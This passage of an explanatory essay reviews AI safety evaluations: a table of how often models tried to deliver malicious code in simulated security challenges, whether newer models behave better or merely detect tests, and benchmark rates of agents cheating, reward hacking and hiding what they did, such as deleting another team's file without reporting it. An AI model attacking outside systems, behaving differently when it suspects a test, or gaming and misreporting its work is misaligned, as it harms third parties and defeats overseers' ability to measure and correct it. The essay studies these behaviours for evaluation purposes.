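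The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them complete tasks. If so, finishing the task was a proxy for being useful, and the proxy failed when the task had no permitted solution. That would fit the argument from evolution well. But the researchers had no access to the training details and describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect. They did establish that the model's answers differed from its actions, which resembles the result at Anthropic and Redwood Research, where safety training improved conversation more than actions.

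### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated challenges and ran each challenge several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
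| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

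The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may behave better, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

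We can work out how much suspicion the second explanation needs. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, but otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, it will attack in

0.6 × (1 − *a*)

of them. It attacked in one run out of 300, so *a* would have to be about 99.4%. If its suspicion was common but not nearly universal, part of the improvement must have another cause. Unfortunately, a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so a count of written suspicions can't settle the matter. By the screening calculation for candidates that recognise their tests, an improvement of this second kind would remove no misaligned models at all.

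Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but its true failure rate is also uncertain. If the runs had been independent, the true rate could be up to about 1%. But they covered only 100 different challenges, three times each, so the true rate could be up to about 3% if a model tends to do the same thing each time it gets the same challenge.

Such rates also depend on how many runs offer an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models at work. The search, which did not include the British tests, found four incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system, and no others of similar severity. Most of those records can't have given the model a real system to attack, so four in 481 million is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. All four incidents happened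 when a mistake connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. By comparison, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five when the British institute left internet access on.

### How often agents cheat at ordinary work

The security company Gray Swan tests agents on more ordinary work than breaking into a network, which few users will ask for. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

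In December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The estimates are rough enough that the order of the best few models could easily change. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, for example. But no plausible error could account for the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

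Companies using broadly similar methods, in the same year, have made models whose rates of cheating differ by a factor of nearly 80. A range this wide makes it hard to infer AI's failure rate from the human one. Whatever determines these rates varies between training processes, and developers can presumably influence it.

The rates vary with the task as well. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and at least one model never took them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks. In July 2026 the British institute tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model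 the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A single percentage therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks and should not be treated as a measure of the model's general honesty.

These comparisons also don't show why one model is better than another. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic could have changed the data, the scoring, the safety training and much else. Any of these changes could have helped lower the rate, and one could even have made things worse while the others outweighed it. To find a cause, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest constant, as they did with the security class, the line that permitted cheating and the label on a teammate's work. They have mostly done this with models they could retrain or rerun cheaply, and nobody outside the companies can do it with a leading model's training.

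### What happens as models become more capable

The British results contain some evidence about how greater ability affects behaviour. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when its reasoning included a reason for stopping, the main one was that the attack would not work. Its successors attacked in 7% and then 32% of runs. The absence of attempts by GPT-5.5 may therefore partly reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of inclination. Claude Opus 4.8 also stopped mainly because of practical obstacles, and the more capable Mythos 5 attacked far more often.

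This supports the commenter who replied to Barnett and colleagues that some bad behaviour appears only when a system is capable enough. It doesn't show that greater capability always makes behaviour worse, because Opus 5.5, one of the newest models compared, never attacked and mostly rejected the attack in its reasoning as harmful or out of bounds. Barnett and colleagues would add that the institute noticed the problem while the models were still weak enough for a programmer to turn one down, and that they expect people to make AI safer by catching problems early in this way.

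Testers can partly compensate for a model's lack of ability by making misconduct easy, for example by leaving a password where the agent will find it. This lets them see what the model would do if the obstacles disappeared, but only if it believes the situation is real. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 24% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore be higher or lower than its rate would be on the real internet. A model with far greater abilities would probably be even harder to fool, and testers can't safely check outside a simulation what it would do with the power to take over, which is the behaviour people most want to know about.
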